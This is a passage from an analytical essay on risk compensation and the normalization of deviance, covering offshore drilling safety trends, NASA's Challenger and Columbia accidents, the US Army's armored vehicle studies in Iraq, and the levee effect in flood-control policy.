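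With only four incidents in 2021, one more or fewer would have changed the rate by a quarter, so the rise is weak evidence that drilling had become more dangerous. Fires are more common, but their trend is no easier to interpret. They fell from 144 in 2009 to 71 in the 2017 fiscal year, then rose to 117 in 2021. BSEE attributes part of the rise to small kitchen fires and to a clearer definition that covers soot and smells. Companies also removed more than 1,800 old shallow-water platforms in about a decade for economic reasons, which reduced the number of minor accidents. The committee found the trends inconclusive.

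Equipment failures are far more common than blowouts. In 2017, operators in the Gulf reported 1,129 failures involving blowout preventers, on more than three quarters of the rigs, according to the Project On Government Oversight. Crews generally found them during tests and inspections, which are meant to catch such failures. The number would be more worrying if managers assumed that blowout preventers always work.

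Issues in Science and Technology's *Ten Years Into the Gulf Research Program* notes that no blowout like Macondo has followed. This is weak evidence of whether the reforms reduced the risk, because such disasters are rare enough that a gap this long would be unsurprising either way. If there would have been one every 20 years on average without the reforms, the chance of none in the 13 years to 2023 would have been 52 percent. If the reforms had halved that risk, the chance would have been 72 percent.

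### Whether companies used the protection on harder wells

The new capping equipment is the most likely source of risk compensation, because operators need access to such equipment to get a drilling permit. It limits the damage from a blowout but does not make one less likely, and it allows drilling that regulators might otherwise forbid. If companies therefore drill more wells, or more difficult ones, blowouts could become more frequent, though each would do less harm.

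Wells appear to have become harder to drill. The Project On Government Oversight reported in 2018 that drilling was moving to deeper water, deeper wells, and more extreme temperatures and pressures. Manufacturers were designing some blowout preventers for 20,000 or 25,000 psi. But companies may have ordered this equipment for wells they had already decided to drill.

The available studies do not settle the matter. Muehlenbachs and colleagues' data end in 2010, before the reforms, and the National Academies' committee could not estimate the risk well enough to measure an offset. A better test would compare the pressure and depth of the wells that companies chose before and after they gained access to capping equipment. It would have to allow for changes in the price of oil and for differences in management, because the companies drilling the hardest wells may also be the most careful. Audits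 found twice as many deficiencies in the safety systems of operators with old shallow-water wells as in those of deepwater operators.

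## NASA and the Space Shuttle

NASA, the American space agency, formally reviewed almost everything. Before each flight of the Space Shuttle, its reusable spacecraft, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and officials at three higher levels reviewed the evidence in turn. NASA still lost two Shuttles, each with seven people aboard. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, 16 minutes before it was due to land.

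### A joint with a backup seal

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the Shuttle. Each was a stack of steel segments, and burning gas that leaked from a joint between segments could destroy the vehicle. Morton Thiokol, the manufacturer, put two rubber O-rings in each joint, a main ring and a backup, and packed putty in front of them to shield them from the heat. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

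The backup ring had some of the side effects that Sagan warned about in spare parts. To make room for it, Thiokol lengthened one of the joint's interlocking steel edges, which made the joint bend more under pressure. Technicians could also now check for leaks by pumping air between the rings, but the air blew holes in the putty that could later let jets of hot gas reach the main ring. NASA raised the pressure of this check in stages from 50 to 200 psi to make sure the putty wasn't hiding a bad ring. In a similar joint at the booster's nozzle, the share of flights with heat damage to the rings then rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent.

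A 1977 test showed that the pressure of a firing booster would open the joint, although Thiokol had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. NASA nevertheless listed the joint in 1980 as having a working backup, while acknowledging in the same document that nobody could verify that the backup would work once pressure passed about 40 percent of its maximum.

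In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup might fail and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could kill the crew. NASA's rules required most systems to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Headquarters signed one in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA officials later said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied this.

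### Flying with damaged rings

Gas first eroded a main ring on the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, to a depth of 0.053 inches. Reviewers did not consider this damage before the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, while a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Based on that 5 percent margin, NASA agreed to accept some erosion and keep flying.

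Managers also kept relying on the backup rings. In January 1985, hot gas got past the main rings in two joints between booster segments. A chart for headquarters the next month listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had officially stopped treating the joint as redundant more than two years earlier. That April, a main ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. It eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and gas began to erode the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

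This resembles risk compensation, since managers tolerated damage to one barrier because they trusted another, much as BP's engineers did at Macondo. But the backup had been in the design from the start, so NASA wasn't responding to a new safety gain. NASA also didn't become more cautious in 1982, when it officially lost confidence in the backup. That suggests it would have kept flying without a backup, though the evidence is imperfect because many managers didn't believe the new classification. Glynn Lunney, who had managed the Shuttle program, testified that he had expected two working seals unless the parts happened to fit badly.

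### The launch in the cold

The damage in January 1985 occurred on the coldest launch until then, with the joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Thiokol then tested how quickly a compressed ring sprang back when the metal pressing on it moved away. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75 it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26 degrees. In a telephone conference the evening before, which the Rogers Commission reconstructed from testimony, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 degrees. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the evidence and complained that Thiokol's limit might delay the launch until April. Thiokol's staff left the call for half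 an hour to confer. A senior executive told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching.

Hardy also pointed out that night that if gas got past the main ring, the backup would be in position to seal. Thiokol estimated that this was true for about the first sixth of a second after ignition, before the joint opened too far. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, feared that the cold would delay the main ring's response beyond that time, but he could not quantify his concern when the others asked him to.

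Contractors normally had to show that a flight was safe. Lund testified that this time Thiokol had tried to prove the motor would fail, but could not. Better evidence was available, but the managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damage. Counting every flight, the commission found damage on 3 of the 20 at 66 degrees or warmer and on all 4 at 63 degrees or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300. The two officials at the top of the launch decision chain did not hear about the dispute, because Mulloy and his superior at Marshall considered it settled at their level.

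### What managers and engineers believed

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100.

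The estimates for the Shuttle's main engines, which did not cause the accident, show that engineers also disagreed with one another.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Feynman, counting only undiscovered faults | at least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
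| An independent consultant to NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Columbia's last mission was the Shuttle's 113th flight and the second to end in the loss of a Shuttle. If the risk of losing a Shuttle had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses in 113 flights would have been about 31 percent. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been less than one in a million.

Feynman could not tell whether managers believed their own figure or used it to reassure the government that funded them. The answer matters because risk compensation depends on how safe people think they are. Some managers probably did believe it. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver in 1983, told the commission that the boosters had seemed among the least worrisome parts of the program.

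### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called NASA's gradual acceptance of the damage "the normalization of deviance". As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarizes her account, behavior that had once been anomalous "incrementally became redefined as normal". She attributed this to a culture of production pressure, businesslike efficiency, deference to hierarchy and rule-following. Rule-following could contribute because NASA's rules allowed waivers, so people could follow procedure and still accept more damage every year.

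NASA officials mistakenly treated the shuttle's survival on earlier flights as proof that it was safe. They noted that O-ring erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed and has no safety factor. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. The 24 safe flights before Challenger were also weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 38 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

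This differs from risk compensation because NASA had no safety gain to offset. Nobody had made the joint safer between 1981 and 1986, so there was no expected fall in harm, and the offset share can't be calculated. One could say that each safe landing produced a perceived gain, in which case NASA was like the company in Trammell's model that overestimates its safety. But NASA needed to recognize that it hadn't made the joint safer, which is a different remedy from keeping an agency from taking more risk after a real safety gain.

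Schedule pressure explains why NASA wanted to keep flying. It had promised routine and economical access to space. The Shuttle flew nine times in 1985, and the Rogers Commission found that the effort to reach 24 missions a year had compressed crew training and left the program short of spare parts. Feynman argued that NASA loosened its standards, often with apparently logical arguments, because engineers could not keep up with the schedule under the original ones. Most of the O-ring record therefore fits a gradual loosening of standards under schedule pressure, with trust in the backup O-ring as one of the arguments that made it look reasonable.

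### Caution after Challenger, and its decline

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how sharply the government cut back after 1986. NASA redesigned the booster joint and did not fly for 32 months. President Reagan ended NASA's business of launching private satellites, the Air Force and intelligence agencies stopped relying on the Shuttle, and the government abandoned a launch site in California before it opened. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reported that such decisions had reduced the demand for launches. From its return in September 1988 until the loss of Columbia, the Shuttle flew about six times a year, a quarter of the rate NASA had once planned.

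This is compensation in reverse, since NASA flew less after learning that flying was more dangerous than it had thought. Part of the reduction was unavoidable, because NASA had one fewer Shuttle and could not use the old joint.

The caution started to fade less than three years after flights resumed, much as it did in the drug companies that had made serious errors. In 1991, NASA set out to cut Shuttle costs by 3 to 5 percent a year, partly because of a perception that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and built a bloated safety program. In 1995, an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and concluded that NASA could therefore manage with considerably less oversight and a smaller safety organization. NASA's own safety panel replied that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency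 which may lead to serious mishaps".

The Kraft committee's advice is the clearest sign of risk compensation in the Shuttle's history, because the committee used a supposed safety gain to justify removing protection. NASA largely followed the advice, and in 1996 it transferred to a private contractor much of the daily work, including some safety inspections. The Shuttle workforce shrank by 42 percent between 1993 and 2002. In 2001, a senior NASA official testified that the risk had fallen by more than a factor of five. He also boasted that the Shuttle could carry over 70 percent more to the space station, and that it now routinely launched within five-minute windows that NASA would not have attempted ten years earlier.

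However, NASA was also short of money. The Shuttle budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, and in early 1995 the program's projected needs for the next five years exceeded its likely funding by $2.5 billion. NASA would have had to cut staff even if everyone had still thought the Shuttle was as dangerous as before. The belief that the Shuttle was mature probably made the cuts easier to defend and may have made them deeper.

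### Columbia

Columbia was lost because a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing, which let in superheated air when the Shuttle returned to Earth. Foam had struck Shuttles before without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. A few months earlier, a large piece had come off during another launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the goal of finishing a section of the International Space Station on time had encouraged managers to keep flying. During Columbia's flight, some engineers tried to get pictures of the wing, but managers believed foam could not seriously harm it and were anxious to stay on schedule.

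Accepting the foam strikes was normalization of deviance again, and Vaughan wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the two accidents. It was not compensation, because NASA had added no protection that could have made managers more willing to accept the strikes. The redesigned booster joint did not cause another accident, so this safety gain seems to have lasted.

NASA grounded the Shuttle again until July 2005. Before flights resumed, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to stop the foam from breaking off, film launches better, and develop ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit. But NASA had let earlier improvements lapse, and the board had no confidence that vigilance after an accident would keep the Shuttle safe for more than a few years. The board recommended giving control of technical requirements and waivers to an authority independent of the managers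 responsible for budgets and schedules.

### What the reviews did

NASA's reviews could have stopped Challenger's launch, since George Hardy of the Marshall Space Flight Center would not have overruled a contractor that refused to recommend it. The reviews had also produced the necessary evidence. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall showed headquarters a full history of the O-ring damage, which the Rogers Commission thought detailed enough to require action before the next flight. But Thiokol and Marshall concluded in the same briefing that it was safe to keep flying.

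More often, reviewers approved the risk. Once NASA had accepted erosion on one flight, it treated similar damage on later flights as within past experience and reviewed it only briefly. Warnings also failed to reach senior officials. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that mentioned the effect of cold was reduced to a one-page chart that omitted it before reaching headquarters. That December, Thiokol's Brian Russell asked for the ring problem to be marked as closed, although engineers were still working on it. When the commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff entered the closure by mistake five days before Challenger's launch, and none of the review papers for that flight mentioned the rings.

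Feynman found much better practice in the Shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested each new version as a skeptical customer would, and everyone treated an error found in testing as a serious failure even though it had harmed nobody. By that standard, the first eroded ring would have counted as a failure of the joint. The group had found only about six unexpected errors in the program's history. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they considered them no longer necessary.

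## The US Army's purchase of armored vehicles

The US Army, like NASA, has no counterpart to compare it with, but its battalions in Iraq received better-armored vehicles at different times. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan used these differences in timing to estimate how many lives the armor saved once soldiers and insurgents had adjusted to it.

### Two rounds of armor

Insurgents started using homemade bombs within months of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. These bombs caused 50 to 80 percent of American deaths from the summer of 2005 until the spring of 2008, according to *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009). When the war began, only 2 percent of the Army's Humvees, the light trucks that soldiers used for everyday travel, had armor.

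*The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2010) describes two programs in which the Army replaced its vehicles. In the first, from late 2005 to early 2008, the Army replaced light vehicles costing about $50,000 each with medium ones costing $170,000, which were Humvees with factory-fitted armor. In the second, from late 2007 through 2008, it replaced about 9,000 of the medium vehicles with heavy ones costing $600,000 each. The heavy vehicles were MRAPs (mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles), which stand high off the ground and have a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below.

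Military planners resisted buying more armor, partly because they expected insurgents to respond with bigger bombs. Defense Secretary Robert Gates overrode them in 2007. By 2012 the Pentagon had spent at least $45 billion on nearly 27,000 mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs), according to Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012).

A Marine general told Congress in 2007 that the new MRAPs were "up to 400 percent more effective" than armored Humvees at reducing injuries and deaths. In 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, said that troops in an MRAP were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in a Humvee. That can't be literally true if most people in a Humvee survived. *Tell-Tale MRAPS* (Lamb, 2017) gives casualty rates, counting dead and injured, of 22 percent in armored Humvees and 6 percent in MRAPs. Carter presumably meant that troops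 in an MRAP were 14 times less likely to die.

The Pentagon once estimated that MRAPs had saved as many as 40,000 lives, almost ten times the number of Americans who had died in Iraq by the end of 2008. Rohlfs and Sullivan, quoted in *The MRAP*, explained that the Pentagon had counted everyone riding in an attacked MRAP as a life saved, which assumes that all of them would have died in a Humvee. *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* reports a later estimate of more than 2,000 lives saved in Afghanistan.

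### Comparing battalions

The main study is Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*. It covers 424 units, mostly battalions of a few hundred soldiers, and has 3,673 monthly records from a period of 71 months. Each record gives the number of soldiers who died and an estimate of how many vehicles of each type the unit had. The basic equation is

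deaths = (a × light vehicles) + (b × medium vehicles) + (c × heavy vehicles) + other factors

The study estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from the records. The difference *b* − *a* is the change in a unit's monthly deaths when a medium vehicle replaces a light one, and *c* − *b* is the change when a heavy one replaces a medium one.

The other factors matter because the war changed so much from month to month. The Army lost an average of 34 soldiers a month, but the number varied widely. If armor happened to arrive as the fighting died down, a simple comparison would make it look as if the vehicles had caused the calm. Rohlfs and Sullivan therefore estimated seven versions of the equation with different controls. The strictest versions control for lasting differences between units and for conditions in each province in each month, so a unit's deaths affect the estimate only if they differ from what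 its own history and its neighbors' losses would predict.

The table shows the change in a unit's deaths per month for every 100 light vehicles replaced. Each range covers the seven versions, and a minus sign means fewer deaths.

| Type of unit | Medium instead of light | Heavy instead of light |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | −0.04 to −0.43 | −0.05 to −0.31 |
| Armored and cavalry | −0.03 to +0.21 | −0.06 to +0.31 |
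| Administrative and support | 0 to +0.12 | −0.02 to +0.08 |
| Other (such as artillery, engineers and military police) | −0.02 to −0.28 | −0.01 to −0.31 |

Medium armor seems to have reduced infantry deaths. If each vehicle lasted three years, as the study assumes, the smallest estimate implies one life saved for every 63 vehicles, and the largest implies one for every 6 or 7. Rohlfs and Sullivan prefer the larger estimates, which come from the versions of their analysis with the most controls and imply a cost of $1 million to $2 million per life saved. They treat any cost below $7.5 million per life as worthwhile, based on what people typically pay or give up to reduce their own risk of death.

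The largest estimates are hard to believe, though. The average infantry unit in the sample had about 52 medium vehicles and lost one soldier every 21 months. By the preferred estimates, it would have lost one about every four months if it had used light vehicles instead. Most of the infantry estimates are also statistically insignificant. Medium armor probably saved lives, but perhaps far fewer than one for every seven vehicles.

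Heavy armor brought no clear further gain. To justify their extra cost, 100 heavy vehicles would have had to prevent about 0.16 more deaths a month than 100 medium ones, and they did not do so for any type of unit in any of the seven versions. For the infantry, the average difference was close to zero and slightly favored the medium vehicles.

### The calm when the heavy vehicles arrived

Kniesner, Leeth and Sullivan (2013), in *Evaluating the Tradeoffs Between Dollars Spent and Lives Saved in Military Settings*, present the heavy vehicles as a case of offsetting behavior and cite Peltzman's work on cars. They conclude that the behavior of American troops or of the enemy must have cancelled the vehicles' benefit, because engineering studies had shown MRAPs to be safer, yet deaths did not fall appreciably.

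The original study points to a simpler explanation, that most of the heavy vehicles arrived after attacks had declined and so had fewer casualties to prevent. Army casualties peaked around June 2007 and then fell quickly, but the heavy vehicles did not arrive in large numbers until the following winter. A typical medium vehicle belonged to a unit that had deaths or injuries on 0.44 days a month, compared with 0.10 for a typical heavy vehicle.

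Because the heavy vehicles had served in conditions about a quarter as dangerous as average, Rohlfs and Sullivan made a rough correction by multiplying the estimated effect for the infantry by four. On that basis, replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones would have cost between $1.4 million and $4.1 million per life saved, well within their limit. They call this evidence only suggestive, and it assumes that armor's benefit rises in proportion to danger, which may be wrong. But the correction shows why the lack of a further gain doesn't imply that changed behavior offset all of the benefit. The share offset depends on how many lives heavy armor should have saved in those months, which may have been very few.

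### What the units did differently

In the study's most striking result, more soldiers in armored and cavalry units seemed to die after the units received better-armored trucks. These units also had tanks and other tracked vehicles. Rohlfs and Sullivan found the result strange and looked for an explanation in the records of how far each kind of vehicle had traveled.

These units drove their tracked vehicles about 62 fewer miles a month for every light vehicle that a medium one replaced. The average tank or tracked troop carrier covered about 150 miles a month, so five replacements reduced tracked driving by about as much as two tracked vehicles normally covered. If commanders left tanks behind because the trucks had become safe enough, they gave up one form of protection because another had improved, much as BP's engineers accepted weaker cement because they trusted later checks.

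In a reply to a critic, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, say that units given heavy vehicles used their trucks more and their tanks less. Their earlier figures support only part of this:

- Wheeled vehicles did not travel significantly farther in armored and cavalry units after either replacement.
- The drop in tracked mileage was clearest when medium vehicles replaced light ones. Units with heavy vehicles drove their tracked vehicles slightly more than units with medium ones.
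- The rise in deaths with heavy vehicles is statistically significant only in the version with the most controls.

The move away from tanks was therefore mainly part of the first program, and it can't explain why heavy vehicles saved no more lives than medium ones. How much protection the soldiers lost is also uncertain. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* gives a casualty rate of 15 percent for the Army's main tank, between the rates for MRAPs and armored Humvees. By those figures, soldiers who moved from tanks to medium vehicles were in more danger, while those who moved to MRAPs were in less. However, tanks may have drawn the worst attacks, which would make them look less protective than they were.

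The artillery, engineers, military police and similar units provide better evidence of added exposure. In the estimates that allow for lasting differences between units, each medium vehicle that replaced a light one added about 340 miles a month to the unit's total, and each heavy one added about 600. The average truck in the whole sample covered 467 miles a month. Deaths in these units still appear to have fallen, though the estimates are imprecise. If the armor led to the extra driving, these units plausibly offset part of the safety gain by taking more risk.

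The Army's rules about which vehicles could leave the base may have increased the mileage, even if drivers' attitude to risk did not change. By the end of the first program, the Army used its few remaining light vehicles only on bases, so a unit that received an armored truck could send it on trips that its old vehicle was no longer allowed to make.

### Insurgents, weight and boldness

Even if the Army takes no additional risk, armor can also fail to reduce deaths because the enemy adapts to it. As armored Humvees became common in Iraq, insurgents buried large bombs in the road to strike the vehicles from below, where they were weakest. After the MRAPs arrived, according to one American commander in Baghdad, the insurgents had to build bigger and more sophisticated bombs. Rohlfs and Sullivan suggest that insurgents may also have shifted their attacks to soldiers on foot.

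The vehicles' weight caused other problems, which, like the dim light of the miner's lamp, were drawbacks of the equipment itself. MRAPs could not get through narrow streets or over rough ground, and Rohlfs and Sullivan had heard of soldiers avoiding certain dirt roads and bridges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, some MRAPs in Afghanistan reportedly went unused because of their size and weight. Before most of the vehicles arrived, Krepinevich and Wood (2007) warned in *Of IEDs and MRAPs* that they would need much more fuel, which would put more convoys of lightly armored supply trucks on the roads. They asked whether this would give insurgents more targets.

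Soldiers may also have become more willing to take risks. This would be the closest parallel to a driver who takes more risks with better tires, but Rohlfs and Sullivan only suggest it. They knew how far vehicles traveled, but not whether soldiers chose more dangerous routes, drove faster or stayed out longer. Lamb and colleagues don't measure boldness either, but they regard greater boldness as an advantage of MRAPs because it helped troops respond quickly to ambushes.

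### Deaths per attack and deaths per unit

The critic was Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist with the Marine Corps who had urged the Corps to buy MRAPs as early as 2006. Gayl (2013) objected that the study did not examine how each soldier died or whether the soldier was in a vehicle, and that it assumed MRAPs made units behave worse and discounted evidence that they made units behave better. He preferred to examine casualties attack by attack. Citing figures from the Pentagon's inspector general, he told Breaking Defense that for every four or five soldiers who died in armored Humvees hit by bombs, one died in MRAPs hit by similar bombs.

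Rohlfs and Sullivan did not dispute that a soldier whose vehicle hits a bomb is safer in an MRAP. They replied that deaths per attack measure the danger once an attack has begun, but the Army also needed to know how many soldiers it would lose overall, since the vehicles could change how often insurgents attacked and whom.

Suppose some units in armored Humvees suffer 100 attacks on their vehicles, which kill 10 soldiers, and lose another 10 soldiers on foot. Suppose also that MRAPs cut deaths per attack by four fifths, roughly as Gayl's figures suggest.

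| | Attacks on vehicles | Deaths in vehicles | Deaths on foot | Total deaths | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armored Humvees | 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 | – |
| MRAPs, nothing else changes | 100 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0% |
| MRAPs, insurgents turn to soldiers on foot | 50 | 1 | 17 | 18 | 75% |
| MRAPs, units patrol twice as much | 200 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 150% |
| MRAPs, insurgents give up half their attacks on vehicles | 50 | 1 | 10 | 11 | −13% |

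Deaths per attack on a vehicle are the same in every row with MRAPs, but total deaths range from 11 to 24. Only the row in which units patrol more shows risk compensation. An engineer can choose between two hulls using deaths per attack, but a defense secretary deciding whether to spend $45 billion needs an estimate of total deaths.

The last row resembles another of Gayl's arguments, that MRAPs reduced the number of insurgent attacks, used up the insurgents' bombs faster and made their preparations easier to spot. His attack-by-attack method would not measure the reduction in attacks, because it counts only attacks that took place.

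Rohlfs and Sullivan's method could miss much of the benefit of MRAPs too. They compared units in the same province and month, so if MRAPs made a whole province safer, units without them would benefit too, and the comparison would not show the improvement. They acknowledge that their study may leave out a reduction in the number of bomb attacks. The method could also overstate the benefit. If insurgents avoided a battalion with MRAPs and attacked its neighbor instead, the first battalion's deaths would fall relative to the second's even if the total stayed the same.

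Gayl also argued that the Army had hundreds of heavy vehicles earlier than the study's data showed. Rohlfs and Sullivan conceded that some were missing from the official count, but doubted that this affected their conclusion, since the Army had 8,500 at the peak.

### Other evidence for the heavy vehicles

Lamb and colleagues argue that MRAPs worked. When the vehicles began to reach Iraq in November 2007, bombs accounted for almost 60 percent of American casualties. By December 2008, with 10,000 MRAPs in the country, that share had fallen to 5 percent. The general decline in violence can't easily explain the drop, because it would have reduced other casualties too. But the share would also fall if insurgents switched from bombs to shooting at soldiers on foot, so the drop doesn't show how many lives the vehicles saved.

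Rohlfs and Sullivan estimated injuries separately from deaths, although Lamb later objected that they had ignored the wounded. Medium vehicles prevented roughly two injuries for each infantry life they saved, but heavy vehicles did not appreciably reduce injuries further. These estimates have the same weakness as the ones for deaths, because few soldiers were being injured when the heavy vehicles arrived.

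Rohlfs and Sullivan did not try to measure whether armor helped units carry out their missions, so their study cannot show whether any extra risk the Army took was worthwhile. If safer trucks let military police patrol a district they had previously avoided, the study would count the added deaths against the armor but leave out whatever the patrols achieved. Armor could also have hindered missions. In guidance to troops in Iraq, General Ray Odierno told them to get out and walk, because armored vehicles cut them off from the people they were there to protect and made their movements predictable.

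Some supporters of MRAPs wanted to use the safety gain to continue the war. In May 2007 General James Conway, the head of the Marine Corps, said that reducing casualties might persuade Americans to allow more time for the war. Lamb and colleagues likewise argue that buying MRAPs earlier would have eased the political pressure to withdraw. If armor kept American forces in Iraq longer, it increased the whole Army's exposure, which comparisons between battalions could not detect.

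## Flood levees and the building behind them

Rohlfs and Sullivan could not tell whether soldiers in better-armored trucks chose more dangerous routes. How people respond to a levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it, is easier to measure because researchers can still count the houses built there decades later. American levees protect 21.3 million people and $2.85 trillion of property, according to Fan (2025).

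### From Gilbert White to New Orleans

According to *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025), the Flood Control Act of 1936 led to the largest expansion of embankments and floodwalls in American history, protecting about 5 percent of the country's land.

The geographer Gilbert White questioned this approach as early as 1942, in his dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal levees, credits White with showing that flood works sometimes fail, and that they can increase the damage when unsuspecting people develop the land behind them. White's best-known line, quoted in the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, is that floods are acts of God, "but flood losses are largely acts of man". He later led a team of six that surveyed urban building on floodplains. By the time Resources for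 the Future's *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks* reported their findings, the country had spent $4 billion on flood control in 21 years.

Researchers now call White's idea the levee effect. A levee stops common floods, so the land behind it looks safe and people build there. When a rare flood gets over or through the levee, it does more damage than it would have before the levee was built.

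In 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 percent of New Orleans. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, attributed the losses to two paradoxes. In the "safe development paradox", federal efforts to make hazardous land safer greatly increase the potential for a catastrophe. In the "local government paradox", local officials do too little to limit the danger, although their citizens suffer most in a disaster. In this account, one government supplies the protection and another decides what people may build behind it.

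The city flooded largely because levees failed, so the loss came partly from faulty protection, as with the miner's lamp, and only partly from what people had built because they relied on the levees.

### The 100-year rule

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps the land that has at least a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, known as the 100-year floodplain. New houses there must have their lowest floor above the height that such a flood would reach, and owners with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance. A 1 percent yearly chance means a 26 percent chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage.

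A levee can release land from these rules. FEMA's *Community Officials* explains that an engineer or a federal agency must first certify that the levee meets the standard for a 100-year flood. FEMA can then accredit the levee and take the land behind it out of the high-risk zone. The National Academies' *Treatment of Levees Within the National Flood Insurance Program* calls this an all-or-nothing approach. Land behind a levee that just meets the standard can be fully released, but none is released if the levee would hold back only a 90-year flood. The question of whether levees should change a area's flood zone arose because many had already held back what people considered 100-year floods, and local communities and contractors wanted the maps to reflect that.

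Larry Buss, who chaired an Army Corps committee on flood proofing, says in *Unnatural Disaster*, an article on the Mississippi floods, that once a levee meets the standard, the land behind it is no longer subject to any floodplain management. Development can proceed as if the floodplain did not exist. Like other limits on a rate of risk, the standard restricts how often the land may flood but not how many people may live there.

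*The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022) gives some idea of how much protection is lost when land is released from floodplain rules. It compared land in Florida on either side of the boundaries in FEMA's early flood maps and found 9 percent less development just inside the regulated zone. In the paper's model of the housing market, the rules reduce expected flood damage by 60 percent. A quarter of this reduction comes from people building on safer land, and three quarters comes from elevating the houses still built in the flood zone.

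If losing the rules had the opposite effect, expected damage behind an accredited levee would be two and a half times what it would be with the rules in force. A levee that cut the chance of a flood by three quarters would reduce expected damage by only 37.5 percent instead of 75 percent, an offset share of 50 percent. This estimate is rough at best, because the Florida study was not about levees, and a raised floor may not help much when a levee breaks and the water is deep.

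The threshold matters less for insurance. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, studied 165 levees and found that the number of flood insurance policies fell by 20 percent after construction. They found no further change when FEMA accredited a levee. Accreditation ends the requirement to buy insurance but also lowers its price, which encourages people to buy it, so the two effects may have canceled out. Only 17 percent of the levees in the national database are accredited, so most households behind levees can't be responding to accreditation.

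In a study of eight American cities, *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, Longenecker (2019) instead attributes the drop in insurance to accreditation. Vinnakota and Ziff's evidence is stronger on this point because they separated the date of construction from the date of accreditation. A household that drops its insurance bears more of the loss from a flood, although the flood itself is no more destructive.

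### When building outweighs the protection

Suppose $100 million of property stands on a floodplain with a 1 in 25 chance of flooding each year, and a flood destroys all of it. Expected damage is $4 million a year. A levee then cuts the yearly chance of flooding to 1 in 100. The table shows what happens as people build more behind the levee.

| | Property at risk | Expected damage per year | Offset share |
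|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | $100 million | $4 million | – |
| Levee, no new building | $100 million | $1 million | 0% |
| Levee, property doubles | $200 million | $2 million | 33% |
| Levee, property grows fourfold | $400 million | $4 million | 100% |
| Levee, property grows fivefold | $500 million | $5 million | 133% |

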